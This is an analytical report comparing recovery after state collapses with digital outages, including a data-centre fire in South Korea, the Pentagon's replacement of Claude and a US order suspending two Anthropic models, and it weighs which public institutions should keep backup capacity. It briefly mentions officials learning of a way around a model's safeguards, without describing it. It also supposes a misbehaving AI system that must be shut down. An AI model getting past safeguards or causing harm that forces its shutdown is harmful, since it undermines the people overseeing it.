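Comparing Iraq with Syria is more useful than comparing it with Japan or Germany, which had almost every advantage at once, making it hard to isolate the effect of any one. Iraq and Syria are neighbours with similar divisions, and a Ba'ath Party had governed each for decades. Syria kept its civil service and its ministries went on working, while Iraq's ministries burned and its new rulers dismissed many of the managers. Both countries dissolved the old army, and in both some former soldiers took up arms. The two also differed in other ways, since Syria's new rulers were Syrian and already had their own administration and army.

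Some of the cleanest evidence comes from comparing institutions within one country, because they share the same wealth, history and occupier. In Baghdad, the guarded hospitals and Oil Ministry fared better than those left unguarded. This shows only that a protected institution can restart sooner, but that is a large part of what a backup is for.

Peace depends on public acceptance of those in charge as well as on ministries. When Somalia's state collapsed in 1991, the northern region of Somaliland also saw fighting but escaped the worst of it, and clan elders there negotiated a settlement. The elders had little money and no ministries, but the public accepted them. Libya's government lacked that acceptance even though it had oil revenue and a payroll.

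Institutions also tend to survive where the damage was lighter to begin with, which makes them look more effective than they are. It is reasonable to think that surviving institutions shorten interruptions to services by months or years, and that they help keep the peace only when armed losers have something to gain from it. The evidence that they bring democracy is weak. There have been too few collapses to estimate any of these effects reliably.

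### Keeping the old regime's people

A state that keeps its offices running after its rulers fall also keeps officials, some of whom have done terrible things. The Americans held Nobusuke Kishi, a minister in Japan's wartime cabinet, for three years as a suspected war criminal, but he became prime minister in 1957. In West Germany, Hans Globke, who had co-written a commentary on the Nazi race laws, ran the chancellor's office for ten years. Chancellor Adenauer told parliament in 1952 that about two-thirds of the senior staff in the Foreign Office were former Nazi party members.

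The occupation of Japan screened about 717,000 people and barred about 200,000 from public life. It judged most of them by the posts they had held, a flaw it shared with Iraq's purge. But about four-fifths of those it barred were military officers, whose army no longer existed, and fewer than 2,000 were career civil servants. The purge therefore did little damage to public services, though it also left many officials who had helped run the war in their jobs.

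Western Germany tried to judge people individually. Germans filled in long questionnaires about their past, and local tribunals placed each person in one of five categories. The tribunals dealt with about 3.6 million cases. They classed only about 1,700 people as major offenders and more than a million as "followers", who usually paid a fine. Tribunals often heard the easy cases first, so by the time they reached serious suspects, the Allies and most Germans had lost interest. A 1951 law then let most dismissed officials return.

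Selective vetting is fairer than mass dismissal in principle, but the number of cases can overwhelm it. A country can keep it manageable by vetting fewer people, perhaps only the heads of ministries and the secret police.

Vetting people also requires evidence of what they did. In the winter of 1989–90, East German protesters occupied the offices of the Stasi, the secret police, while its officers were shredding files. The files the protesters saved later let employers check a person's past. Protecting personnel records during a collapse may be as urgent as protecting pension records.

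Some institutions are not worth keeping. In September 2026 Syria's interim parliament abolished the Counter-Terrorism Court, which Assad had set up after the civil war began, and cancelled its rulings. Sheikh Ali and Lin report that lawmakers received a draft law on transitional justice in November and that officials hope to pass it in January 2027. A UN envoy has urged them to apply it to everyone who committed abuses, on any side. That would include some of the new government's supporters, so such a law would be much harder to pass than a purge aimed only at Assad's people.

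Delaying the removal of a fallen regime's officials can let them escape punishment. Courts in what became West Germany reopened within months of the surrender, with many judges who had served under the Nazis. The People's Court, a Nazi tribunal, had sentenced about 5,000 people to death, but West German prosecutors never won a lasting conviction against any of its judges.

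## Do the lessons of collapsed states apply to AI and digital systems?

Iraq, Libya and Afghanistan lost their governments to war. A dominant AI-enabled actor could instead fail as a computer system does, with services stopping but no unrest in the streets. Services stopped this way in South Korea in September 2025, when a fire shut down its government data centre. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered its staff to stop using the AI model that much of their classified work relied on. Three months later, an American export order cut off customers everywhere from the two most advanced Claude models for 19 days. These losses were far smaller than a state collapse, but they involved technology much closer to what a dominant actor would use.

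### A fire in Daejeon

South Korea's ministries and local governments run many of their computer systems through the National Information Resources Service (NIRS). In 2025 it had about 1,600 systems at three sites, with more than a third of the systems in Daejeon. On 26 September a lithium-ion battery exploded at the Daejeon site during maintenance, starting a fire that burned for nearly 22 hours.

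A fire at a South Korean data centre destroyed 96 of its 647 systems, and staff switched off the other 551 to protect them from the heat. *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* (Lee, 2025) lists the main public-services website, online postal services and the 119 emergency call system among the losses. Three days later, engineers had restored 73 systems, but 16 of the 36 that the government rated most essential were still down.

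After the NIRS fire, families had trouble booking cremations, companies could not use the state's procurement site, and officials without email turned to private messaging apps. The fire also destroyed G-Drive, the cloud storage where officials kept work files. G-Drive had no backup, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*.

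South Korea's government had a standby centre in the city of Gongju but had never opened it. The project had been under way for 13 years. Builders finished in May 2023, and six months later a nationwide outage led experts to call for live duplicates of the most important systems. In 2024 the government set aside 25.1 billion won (about $18 million) to equip Gongju and spent none of it. It budgeted 1.6 billion won for the next year.

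Officials first expected recovery to take at least two weeks, then up to a month for the destroyed systems. Engineers restored the last of the affected systems on 30 December, 95 days after the fire. By then, a fuller count had put the number of affected systems at 709. Parliament approved 392 billion won for emergency equipment, better disaster recovery and a gradual move out of the Daejeon building.

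The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) summarises what state auditors found a year later. The contractor for the battery work had passed it through another company to two unlicensed firms, which did not turn off the power to the battery rack. Five months before the fire, a data centre official refused to let the fire service inspect the building because the server rooms were a security zone. The auditors put the damage at 351 billion won, including social costs, which is nearly six times the centre's own estimate and 14 times the 25 billion won that went unspent on Gongju. Spending that money would probably have shortened the worst of the outage, though it would not have prevented the fire and might not have paid for a duplicate of everything.

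### Counting infections without the computer

One of the systems that stopped was the national register of infectious diseases, which automatically collects reports from doctors and laboratories. It stayed down until 28 October. The disease control agency kept counting cases, using three methods depending on how urgent a disease was.

Doctors phoned the agency's existing public hotline to report the most dangerous diseases, such as viral haemorrhagic fevers. Clinics reported diseases such as measles and hepatitis by phone or fax to their local health centre, which filled in a web form that agency staff had built within 24 hours on Naver, a Korean internet platform. For influenza and COVID-19, selected clinics uploaded weekly spreadsheets through Google Forms.

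After the register came back, health centres entered all the official notifications from the outage, and the agency compared the totals for the middle group of diseases. The makeshift web forms had recorded 3,913 cases and the register showed 4,098, so the forms caught about 95% of them. They did worse on some diseases, recording 350 cases of hepatitis C against 401 in the register and 84 cases of whooping cough against 98. Part of the gap probably came from laboratory results that arrived later. The agency also reports a correlation of 0.99 between the two sets of totals, but that is weak evidence of accuracy, because it would have been just as high if the forms had missed half the cases of every disease. Nobody measured whether reports arrived late.

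The agency had lost its software and access to its records, but it still had trained staff, a hotline, regional offices to check the figures and a law that required doctors to report. The replacement forms also ran on other companies' computers. These advantages explain why the replacement took a day to build. It was simpler because the forms left out names and other personal details, but it covered what the agency most needed to know.

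### The Pentagon replaces Claude

Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026). Staff used it to summarise large volumes of intelligence, help plan operations and write software. Palantir had also built it into the Maven Smart System, which analyses intelligence and helps select targets. Claude had no direct control of weapons.

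The dispute over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons ended in a formal designation on 3 March. Three days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which meant by 2 September. The Pentagon was using Claude in operations against Iran at the time, and its chief AI officer said on 17 March that even starting the transition would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Anthropic did not cut the military off. Fortune (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had discussed a "smooth transition" and wanted troops to keep their tools during major combat.

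Swapping one model for another is simple, a source close to Palantir told Scientific American for *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but the work around the swap was slow. Any replacement needed security approval, and in the Pentagon even installing Microsoft Office can take months. Palantir had to rebuild some of the instructions and automated workflows in Maven that programmers had written with Claude's help. Staff also had to learn how a new model goes wrong, and a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon worried that people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes instead of the new model's.

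Many users resisted the switch away from Claude. A Reuters report in Air Force Times describes staff who delayed it because they were still building workflows in Claude, and developers who did not want to lose the AI agents they had made to search large datasets. One official said that people were doing some of Claude's former work by hand in Excel. An official at another federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle. Some contractors considered removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly, which would have made it an unofficial backup for the new system.

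In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On 10 September, eight days after the deadline, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying it was a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever made it. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). The removal took about seven months, roughly one more than planned. The head of a security contractor had told Reuters that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months, so either the Pentagon hurried the checks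 or his estimate was too high.

Whether the replacements are as good is harder to establish, because the public evidence on either side is mostly opinion. Palantir's technology chief said on television that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*), but he was speaking as a contractor. Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT models to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. But an official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could equal four hours on government systems, and blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, more than the models. Toh and Mullins still doubted in late October that the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

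Claude could still return. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Anthropic petitioned the full court for a rehearing on 13 October, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

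In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 alongside Mythos 5, a more powerful model with strong hacking abilities that it offered only to selected organisations. Three days after Fable 5's release, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and its own employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone. Officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and also worked on rival models (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Customers had access again on 1 July.

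Security teams probably lost the most. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, and many were using it to look for weaknesses in their own software before attackers found them. More than a hundred technology executives asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Users outside security could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover, or to a competitor's model. Opus 4.8 scored about 11 percentage points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability.

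Governments worried more about the precedent. Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused. President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy models that somebody could switch off overnight, and some European lawmakers called the American power over access a "kill switch". DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) also cites the head of Germany's ifo Institute, who put Europe's share of the world's AI infrastructure at under 5%, compared with 75% for the United States. Businesses drew a similar lesson. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* quotes a note by a Deutsche Bank analyst, who wrote, "You can't rely on something that could be switched off."

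### How much work stops when AI does?

The June withdrawal gave Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, a natural experiment, because the order took the model away from people who had not chosen to give it up. Hua followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The measure was the share of their proposed code changes that went into a project within a week. The basic calculation is

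effect of access = (F₁ − F₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

F is that share for the Fable 5 users, C is the share for the comparison group, and 1 and 0 mark the periods with and without Fable 5. Subtracting the comparison group's change removes anything that affected all programmers, such as holidays.

Access to Fable 5 raised the share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the effect may have been zero. During the ban, 75% of these programmers' code changes named Opus 4.8. They submitted about five changes a day before, during and after the ban. Once Fable 5 returned, only 27% of their code changes named it, perhaps partly because Anthropic had planned to charge extra for it after an introductory period.

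The study is good evidence that losing the best model matters little if the second best is still available. But the programmers had used the best model for only three days, which is not long enough to come to depend on it. The measure also leaves little room for a difference and would not detect worse code, because almost all changes were accepted and the programmers approved 95% of those in a sample themselves.

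Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, studied what happens when AI services stop without warning, using a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 technology providers between January 2025 and October 2026. He matched the AI outages with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain where automated programs trade on small price differences. The blockchain records when someone releases a new trading program and what the existing programs do. The table shows the estimated number of accounts releasing new programs around an eight-hour AI outage, relative to the usual rate, which is set to 1.

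| | Releases compared with usual | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 0.67 | 0.49–0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57–1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51–0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90–1.69 |

Over the four days, releases fell by about 15%, though the interval ranges from almost nothing to 31%. Programs already running did not slow down, and during outages they carried out arbitrage trades at 0.99 times the usual rate. People had used AI to help write the programs, but the programs did not need it to trade.

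If AI had only helped to write a government's pension software, payments would continue through an AI outage and only changes to the rules would have to wait. If an AI model decided each claim as it arrived, decisions would stop at once. The same would happen to a dominant actor that had replaced its officials with AI agents.

A second AI supplier could fail along with the first if the same cloud company hosts both. Of the outages in Wu's registry for which suppliers gave a cause, 27% came from a fault at the supplier's cloud host. Most status reports gave no cause, so the true share could be quite different.

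Earlier evidence comes from Italy, which blocked ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared programmers there with programmers elsewhere, and *Beyond Code* (2025) summarises their results. The ban had no significant effect overall on the amount or quality of code, though programmers resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. ChatGPT was far weaker then than the models of 2026, and few people had relied on it for long, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of losing such tools today.

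Larger effects appear where people had come to rely on AI, although the evidence is thin. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten heavy users in South Korea, mostly students, to work without language models for four days and keep a diary. They put tasks off, abandoned some and accepted lower standards in others. One said she would not have joined during a week with a programming assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Several also understood their work better and felt that it was more their own. Because the study relies on self-reports from ten paid volunteers, it can show what dependence is like but not how common it is.

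But using AI does not always create dependence on it. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant went down, they kept up their faster pace, which suggests that they had learned from it.

### Where the resemblance holds

| | South Korean fire | Claude at the Pentagon | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Iraq's ministries, 2003 |
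|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to restore or replace the service | 95 days | About seven months | 19 days | Years |
| What people used meanwhile | Phones, fax, web forms, two other sites | Claude, until they had moved | Older and rival models | Whatever someone had guarded |
| Who could order the repair | The South Korean government | The Pentagon | The US Commerce Department | A foreign occupier |
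| What they lost for good | G-Drive files | Some custom agents and workflows | Security testing time | Records, buildings and managers |

The clearest similarity with collapsed states is that people discovered their dependence late. Afghan leaders learned only in the last months how much of their army's work foreigners did. The Pentagon, though much richer and better run, had let its classified networks depend on one supplier, and Michael acknowledged the mistake only after that supplier had become a problem.

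Neglect of the standby centre in Gongju also closely resembles that of the dams above Derna. Both governments had expert warnings and set aside money that produced nothing. Libya had the excuse that no single authority controlled the area, but South Korea had a working parliament, honest auditors and plenty of money, and still left its backup unequipped. So a state can fail to maintain its backups without having collapsed.

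Records also matter in both kinds of case. The Trade Ministry official in Baghdad who kept the ration list at home saved a record that the state could not have rebuilt quickly. Nobody had kept a copy of G-Drive elsewhere, so South Korea could buy new servers but could not recover files that existed only on the old ones.

A lack of legal authority can also hinder the recovery of AI services, but in a different way. Iraqi soldiers and officials could not act because nobody with authority told them to. In June 2026 the British and French governments had all the authority they needed at home, but they had no authority over an American company's models. A country that buys AI from abroad may find that the power to restore the service belongs to a foreign government that chose to interrupt it.

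### What the three losses leave out

These similarities concern how a service stops. They are much weaker evidence about what happens next, because in each digital case the state was still working. In South Korea, police had forensic investigators inside the building within days, ministers apologised, parliament voted money and auditors later published the mistakes. No militia tried to take over the data centre. In Washington, the Pentagon and Anthropic fought their dispute in court.

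The losses were also partial. Two of the three South Korean sites kept running. The Pentagon chose the date, had six months' notice and kept using Claude while it looked for a replacement, so it was closer to changing suppliers than to losing one. Customers in June lost a product that most had had for three days. None of the studies of AI outages lasted longer than about three weeks, which is too short for people to retire, forget skills or change jobs.

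Cases like these are also easier to find than worse ones, because a country that recovers in 95 days still has auditors to document what happened. The easier cases probably make recovery look easier than it would be after a dominant actor failed. State collapses may make it look harder, for reasons involving software, outside help and war.

### Software can be copied, habits cannot

The strongest reason to expect a digital society to recover faster than Iraq did is that its data and AI models can be copied. Storing a copy of the G-Drive files in a second city would have prevented their loss in the fire. A government can copy an AI model in hours, and a country that held a working copy of its main AI system could restart it on other machines. A tax office cannot be copied this way, and neither could Iraq's managers and refineries.

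But a copy protects only against damage to the original. The June order applied to the models wherever they were stored, so it took away every copy at once. Anthropic said in its case that it could not switch Claude off remotely, but the majority of the judges answered that the company still shapes each new version and that the Pentagon could not rely on AI "trapped in amber". A stored copy would therefore keep an office running for a while but fall behind anyone still receiving updates.

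Even with a substitute available, the Pentagon's change of AI model went on for seven months. Installing the new model took little time, but getting security approval, rebuilding workflows and training staff took much longer. These are the parts of a digital system that most resemble an institution. Similarly, one order dissolved the Iraqi army, but its replacement took years to build, partly because training and trust between people do not come with the equipment. If a dominant actor failed, the computers might well recover before anything else.

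### Could AI do the rebuilding?

No collapsed state has had advanced AI to help it recover. In Baghdad, an AI system could have read scans of the Health Ministry's scattered papers and rebuilt much of its staff list. It could also have drafted payroll software, answered citizens' questions and coached inexperienced clerks through their first cases, as the AI assistant did for the support workers Brynjolfsson studied. Wu cites research in which AI tools helped programmers complete about a quarter more tasks, and the models have improved since.

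That help depends on the AI surviving the failure. If the dominant actor ran the only capable models, its breakdown would also remove the AI needed for the repair. Wu's traders are a small example. An outage disrupted their writing of new programs but not their existing ones, and writing new programs is what a recovering government would need most. The recovery team would need a model, chips and electricity that did not come from the failed actor, and a reason to believe that the model did not share the fault.

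AI would also speed up some parts of recovery much more than others. Software might be ready in days, but security checks and the delivery of new servers take weeks. In South Korea, the whole recovery took more than three times as long as ministers had first estimated for the destroyed systems, despite ample money and intact staff. In Libya, disputes over who should govern took years to settle, and faster programming would not have shortened them. If anything, cheap software could let two rival governments each set up a tax system, a currency and identity cards before anyone had settled which was legitimate.

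### Who would be left to help?

Every collapsed state had help from countries and institutions that were still functioning. The United States shipped food to Japan, occupiers imported fuel into Iraq, and the UN and foreign banks protected Libya's oil revenue from a rival company. The help was often late and sometimes did harm.

Recovery in the digital cases relied even more on outsiders. South Korea's disease agency used Naver and Google, and engineers rebuilt the destroyed systems in a cloud at another site. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, Google and xAI, and OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. Programmers who lost Fable 5 could still use an older model from the same company. Without these substitutes, the disruption in each case would have been much worse.

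In one respect, recovering from the failure of a globally dominant actor would be harder than recovering from past state collapses, because no substitute would remain. Recovery would have to come from inside the society that had stopped functioning, and no state in the modern record has recovered from collapse that way. Somaliland perhaps comes closest, since its elders made peace without much foreign help, but its people could still farm, herd and trade with the rest of the world in the meantime.

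### Damage from war

The collapse of a state is worse than a digital failure would be, because war adds to the damage. Looters and saboteurs did much of the harm in Iraq, and the American hospitals and power engineers who came later worked under fire. In Libya, fighting between rival camps was one reason that nobody could finish the repairs at Derna. If a dominant AI-enabled actor stopped because of a fault or a bankruptcy, the water pipes, the hospitals and the people who knew how to run them would probably still be there. After the fire in South Korea, for example, engineers could go to work the next day.

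A government can also lose many services without violence. Staff in Daejeon switched off 85% of the systems that went down, and those machines were undamaged. A government that had to stop a misbehaving AI system from spreading harm would face the same choice on a larger scale, because shutting it down would also shut down everything that ran on it.

Peace might not last if payments stopped for long. In Baghdad, former soldiers protested when nobody paid them and mostly stopped once the occupiers promised to pay them. If wages, benefits and food deliveries all ran through one system, its failure would leave many more people in that position. Such a failure might resemble the Daejeon fire in its first week, but come to resemble Iraq if payments had not resumed after a few months.

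### Matching the case to the failure

The best precedent therefore depends on how the actor fails. If it simply stops, South Korea is a fair guide to the first weeks, as long as other institutions still have staff and legal powers. If it withdraws its services from a region or country, the events of June 2026 are a closer match, except that people would have depended on the services for years rather than three days. If it splits into rival factions, Libya's two governments are the better comparison. The digital cases are little help there because in each one everybody accepted who was in charge.

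The precedents are weakest for an actor that stays in charge but does its job badly. The closest case is NIRS, where state auditors finished an audit in August 2025, a month before the fire. The agency had been keeping equipment for six to nine years, although failure rates rose significantly after four to seven, and it continued to run the country's systems as its machines became less reliable. The auditors noticed because they had their own staff and could demand the records.

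## Which public institutions should be kept able to take over?

No country can maintain a spare copy of its whole government, so it has to choose what to protect. The choice depends on how soon people suffer when a function stops and how long it would take to rebuild without a backup. The rebuilding times below are rough judgements, based where possible on experience in Iraq, Libya, Afghanistan and South Korea.

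| Function | When people suffer | Time to rebuild from nothing | A working backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised force under law | Within days | Years | Several commanders under one lawful authority |
| Food, power and health | Within days | Weeks to years | Stocks, restart plants, manual controls |
| Payments and taxation | Within weeks | Months to years | Cash, local tax offices |
| Courts and lawful succession | At the first dispute over who rules | Years | Succession law, courts outside the capital |
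| Official records | Gradually | Sometimes never | Copies under separate control |
| Independent information | Gradually | Years | Auditors and broadcasters with their own funds |

Organised force comes first because engineers can't make repairs under fire. But it is the exception to the case for duplication, since having a second army can be worse than not having one. Gruetzemacher's priorities for surviving a deliberate shutdown are food, medicines and power, which fits the second row.

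The cost of a backup can change which institutions a government should protect first. Losing records does relatively little immediate harm, but a government should probably start with them because copies are cheap and nobody can recreate a lost original. South Korea learned this when its officials' files burned.

### Restarting a dead grid

Electricity supply has some of the best-developed backups of any public service. Spain and Portugal had to use theirs on 28 April 2025, when their mainland grids collapsed at 12:33 and about 55 million people lost power.

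Most power stations can't restart on their own, because their pumps, fans and control systems need electricity before the station can generate any. A black start, the recovery of a grid that has no power, therefore begins at the few plants that can start without outside help. Some keep a diesel generator or batteries on site, and a hydroelectric dam needs little more than the power to open its gates. The plant energises a nearby line, and operators reconnect customers a block at a time, because a sudden large load would stall the generator. Engineers build several of these small working "islands", bring their alternating currents into step and join them.

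A neighbouring grid that still works can also supply the first power, as happened in Spain after the April 2025 blackout. Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues (2025) report in *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* that Morocco sent about 900 megawatts and France up to 2,000. Spanish black-start plants joined later, according to slides from the official investigation, ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025).

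Portugal had to restart its grid with two of its own plants because its only land neighbour, Spain, had also lost power. The plants were Castelo de Bode, a 159-megawatt dam, and Tapada do Outeiro, a 990-megawatt gas plant that operates only as a reserve and sells nothing on the electricity market. Sizzltek's *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, puts the first successful start at 16:11 and the second at 17:26, so Portugal waited more than three and a half hours for any power of its own.

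PowerPeak Digest reports that after the Iberian blackout, Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reports that it had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00. Spain's four running nuclear reactors shut down safely and took no part in the restart, while gas plants more than doubled their output. Some black-start units failed to start, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, and several local distributors had trouble communicating with large users. The recovery was still quick, partly because Spain could fall back on other plants and two neighbours.

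### Safeguards that did not work

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts led by two people from operators the blackout had not affected. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found no single cause. The blackout was the first in Europe to result from excessively high voltage.

Plants and power lines can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, energy that moves back and forth in the grid without doing useful work. Plants disconnect to avoid damage when voltage rises too far. In Spain, the disconnected plants stopped absorbing reactive power and the lines carried less power, and both changes pushed the voltage up further. Three groups of plants producing about 2,000 megawatts disconnected within about 20 seconds, and the rest followed.

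Spain had several safeguards against this:

- Conventional power stations had a duty to control voltage. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, says a number of them absorbed less than 75% of the reactive power the operator asked for, and that Spain had no penalty for falling short.
- Wind and solar plants could have helped, but Spanish rules didn't require it. The grid operator had noticed the gap and was waiting for its regulator to approve a change, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from a British energy research centre.
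- Spain had large coils for absorbing reactive power, but staff connected them by hand. About 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32, and nobody had time to add the rest.
- An automatic scheme cut off customers when supply fell short. It worked as designed, but those customers had also been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose again. Bialek notes that blocking the scheme would not have saved the grid either.

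Blame is still disputed. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), funded by two Spanish power companies, draws attention to the grid operator. It reports more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning and the year's lowest number of scheduled plants able to control voltage. Spain's competition regulator opened cases against both the operator and the power companies in April 2026 and had announced no results by August. But by both sides' accounts, the grid lacked protection that the rules provided for.

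### What public offices could copy

A pension office's staff may need the government's identity system to log in, the payroll system to get paid and the treasury's software to send money. If all of these stop together, each office has to wait for the others before it can restart. Some offices should therefore be able to open the next morning with their own keys, money, records and legal authority, much as some power plants can start without outside electricity. A country needs only a few such offices, because each can help others to restart.

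Spain's reactors also show that the largest institution may be of little use at the start of a recovery. A finance ministry with thousands of staff might take months to resume work, while a town hall with a list of residents and cash in its safe could hand out emergency payments in the first week.

Parts of a power grid that restart separately must be synchronized before they are reconnected. Public offices likewise need common file formats, the same eligibility rules and an agreed court for disputes. Unless towns settled these matters beforehand, those that restarted separately after a dominant AI-enabled actor failed would end up with incompatible institutions, as Libya did when its rival central banks each issued their own banknotes.

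Help from neighbouring countries contributed most to Spain's recovery. Portugal could not get such help because Spain, its neighbour, had failed at the same time. If one actor dominated the whole world and then failed, every country would be in Portugal's position.

The comparison makes the prospects for institutions look better than they are, because on the night of the blackout the power stations were intact, trained staff were at work and everyone agreed who could give orders. A dominant actor might have replaced the staff years earlier, so 16 hours is closer to a best case than a likely recovery time.

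### Who may give orders

Governments have planned since the Cold War for the sudden death of their leaders. American law lists who becomes president if the president and vice-president die, and one cabinet member stays away when the rest gather at the Capitol for the president's annual address. A 2007 presidential directive required federal agencies to be able to resume essential work at another site within 12 hours and continue for up to 30 days. These preparations cost little compared with the agencies' budgets, and most of the money goes on spare buildings, communications and staff time for exercises.

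These plans are designed for a bomb or a natural disaster. Thirty days is far too short if an office's experienced people have retired, and a second building doesn't help if both buildings rely on the same AI model. A continuity plan for the failure of a dominant actor would have to cover the main system being off for a year or more.

A succession law also needs people who will follow it. Afghanistan's constitution said the first vice-president should take over if the president could not serve. Two days after Kabul fell, Amrullah Saleh declared himself caretaker president on that basis, but he had no army left, and foreign governments mostly ignored him. Courts have a similar weakness because judges depend on others to enforce their rulings. Keeping courts as a backup costs little, though, because most countries already have judges in every region. Those judges need paper copies of the law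 and of current cases, and a rule that lets them sit if the supreme court can't.

### Governments with their own money

Martin Landau, who had defended duplication in public administration, extended this argument to American government in *Federalism, Redundancy and System Reliability* (1973). He argued that two levels of government, each with its own officials, courts and constitutional authority, could keep the system working when one part went wrong, even if the arrangement looks wasteful to reformers who want a single chain of command.

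A second government can take over a service only if it has the money. When the American federal government shut down in the autumn of 2025, it stopped paying for food aid on 1 November. The states already ran the payment cards and had the staff and the records of who qualified, but the programme cost roughly $8 billion a month. Virginia and a few other states paid part of the benefits from their own budgets, and most states could not replace the lost money.

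Switzerland goes further, since its cantons levy their own income taxes and also collect the federal one, which makes the central government depend on local tax offices. The federal power to levy income tax expires in 2035 unless voters renew it. The drawbacks are 26 sets of tax rules and services that differ between rich and poor cantons. But if the federal government stopped working, every canton would still have staff who know how to assess taxes, a safeguard that Saddam's Iraq, run from Baghdad, lacked.

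### Cash, copies and paper

Cash is the simplest backup for electronic payments. When the Iberian grid failed, card terminals stopped and the shops that stayed open mostly took notes and coins. Cash only works as a backup if people can get it and spend it, and both become harder as banks close branches and shops go cashless. Since 2021 Swedish law has required the largest banks to provide cash services, and the government's civil defence leaflet advises households to keep enough cash for a week. Norway tightened its rules in 2024 so that shops have to accept cash. Banks and shops bear the expense of transporting, counting and guarding cash. A week's cash would let a household buy food during repairs to the payment system, but it would not replace a pension.

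Since 2018 Estonia has kept copies of its most important records, including the population, land and court registers, in a data centre in Luxembourg. A treaty gives the site protections like those of an embassy, so Luxembourg's police can't enter it without permission. The arrangement requires a few racks of servers and staff to keep the copies current. Ukraine had no such arrangement when Russia invaded in February 2022. Its parliament had changed the law on storing government data only days earlier, and officials then copied their registers to foreign companies' clouds during the war.

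A host country can block access to what it holds, as happened with the reserves of Afghanistan's central bank. The risk is much smaller for data than for money, because a government that loses access to a copy still has the original. A more likely problem is that nobody can open the files. Estonia's copies would be of little use to a recovering government if only a failed supplier's software could read them, so some should be in plain formats that an ordinary computer can display.

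Manual procedures need people who have used them. In December 2015 hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand. The old equipment still had manual switches, and the crews knew how to use them. Irish hospitals had a harder time in May 2021, when a cyberattack shut down the health service's computers. They worked on paper for weeks, treating urgent cases and cancelling many appointments.

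The US Naval Academy stopped requiring officer cadets to learn navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought the lessons back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. An office that relies on AI could similarly maintain its clerks' skills by having each of them decide a few cases a month unaided and comparing the results with the AI's. Those cases would take longer, but the comparison would also help to detect an AI system that keeps running while making bad decisions.

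### Food, health and news

Physical stocks cost more than files, but they can keep people supplied while services are restored. Finland keeps enough grain for at least six months of normal consumption, along with fuel and medical supplies. It pays for these stocks mainly through a small levy on energy. The money goes into a fund outside the ordinary state budget, so a finance minister looking for savings can't easily take it.

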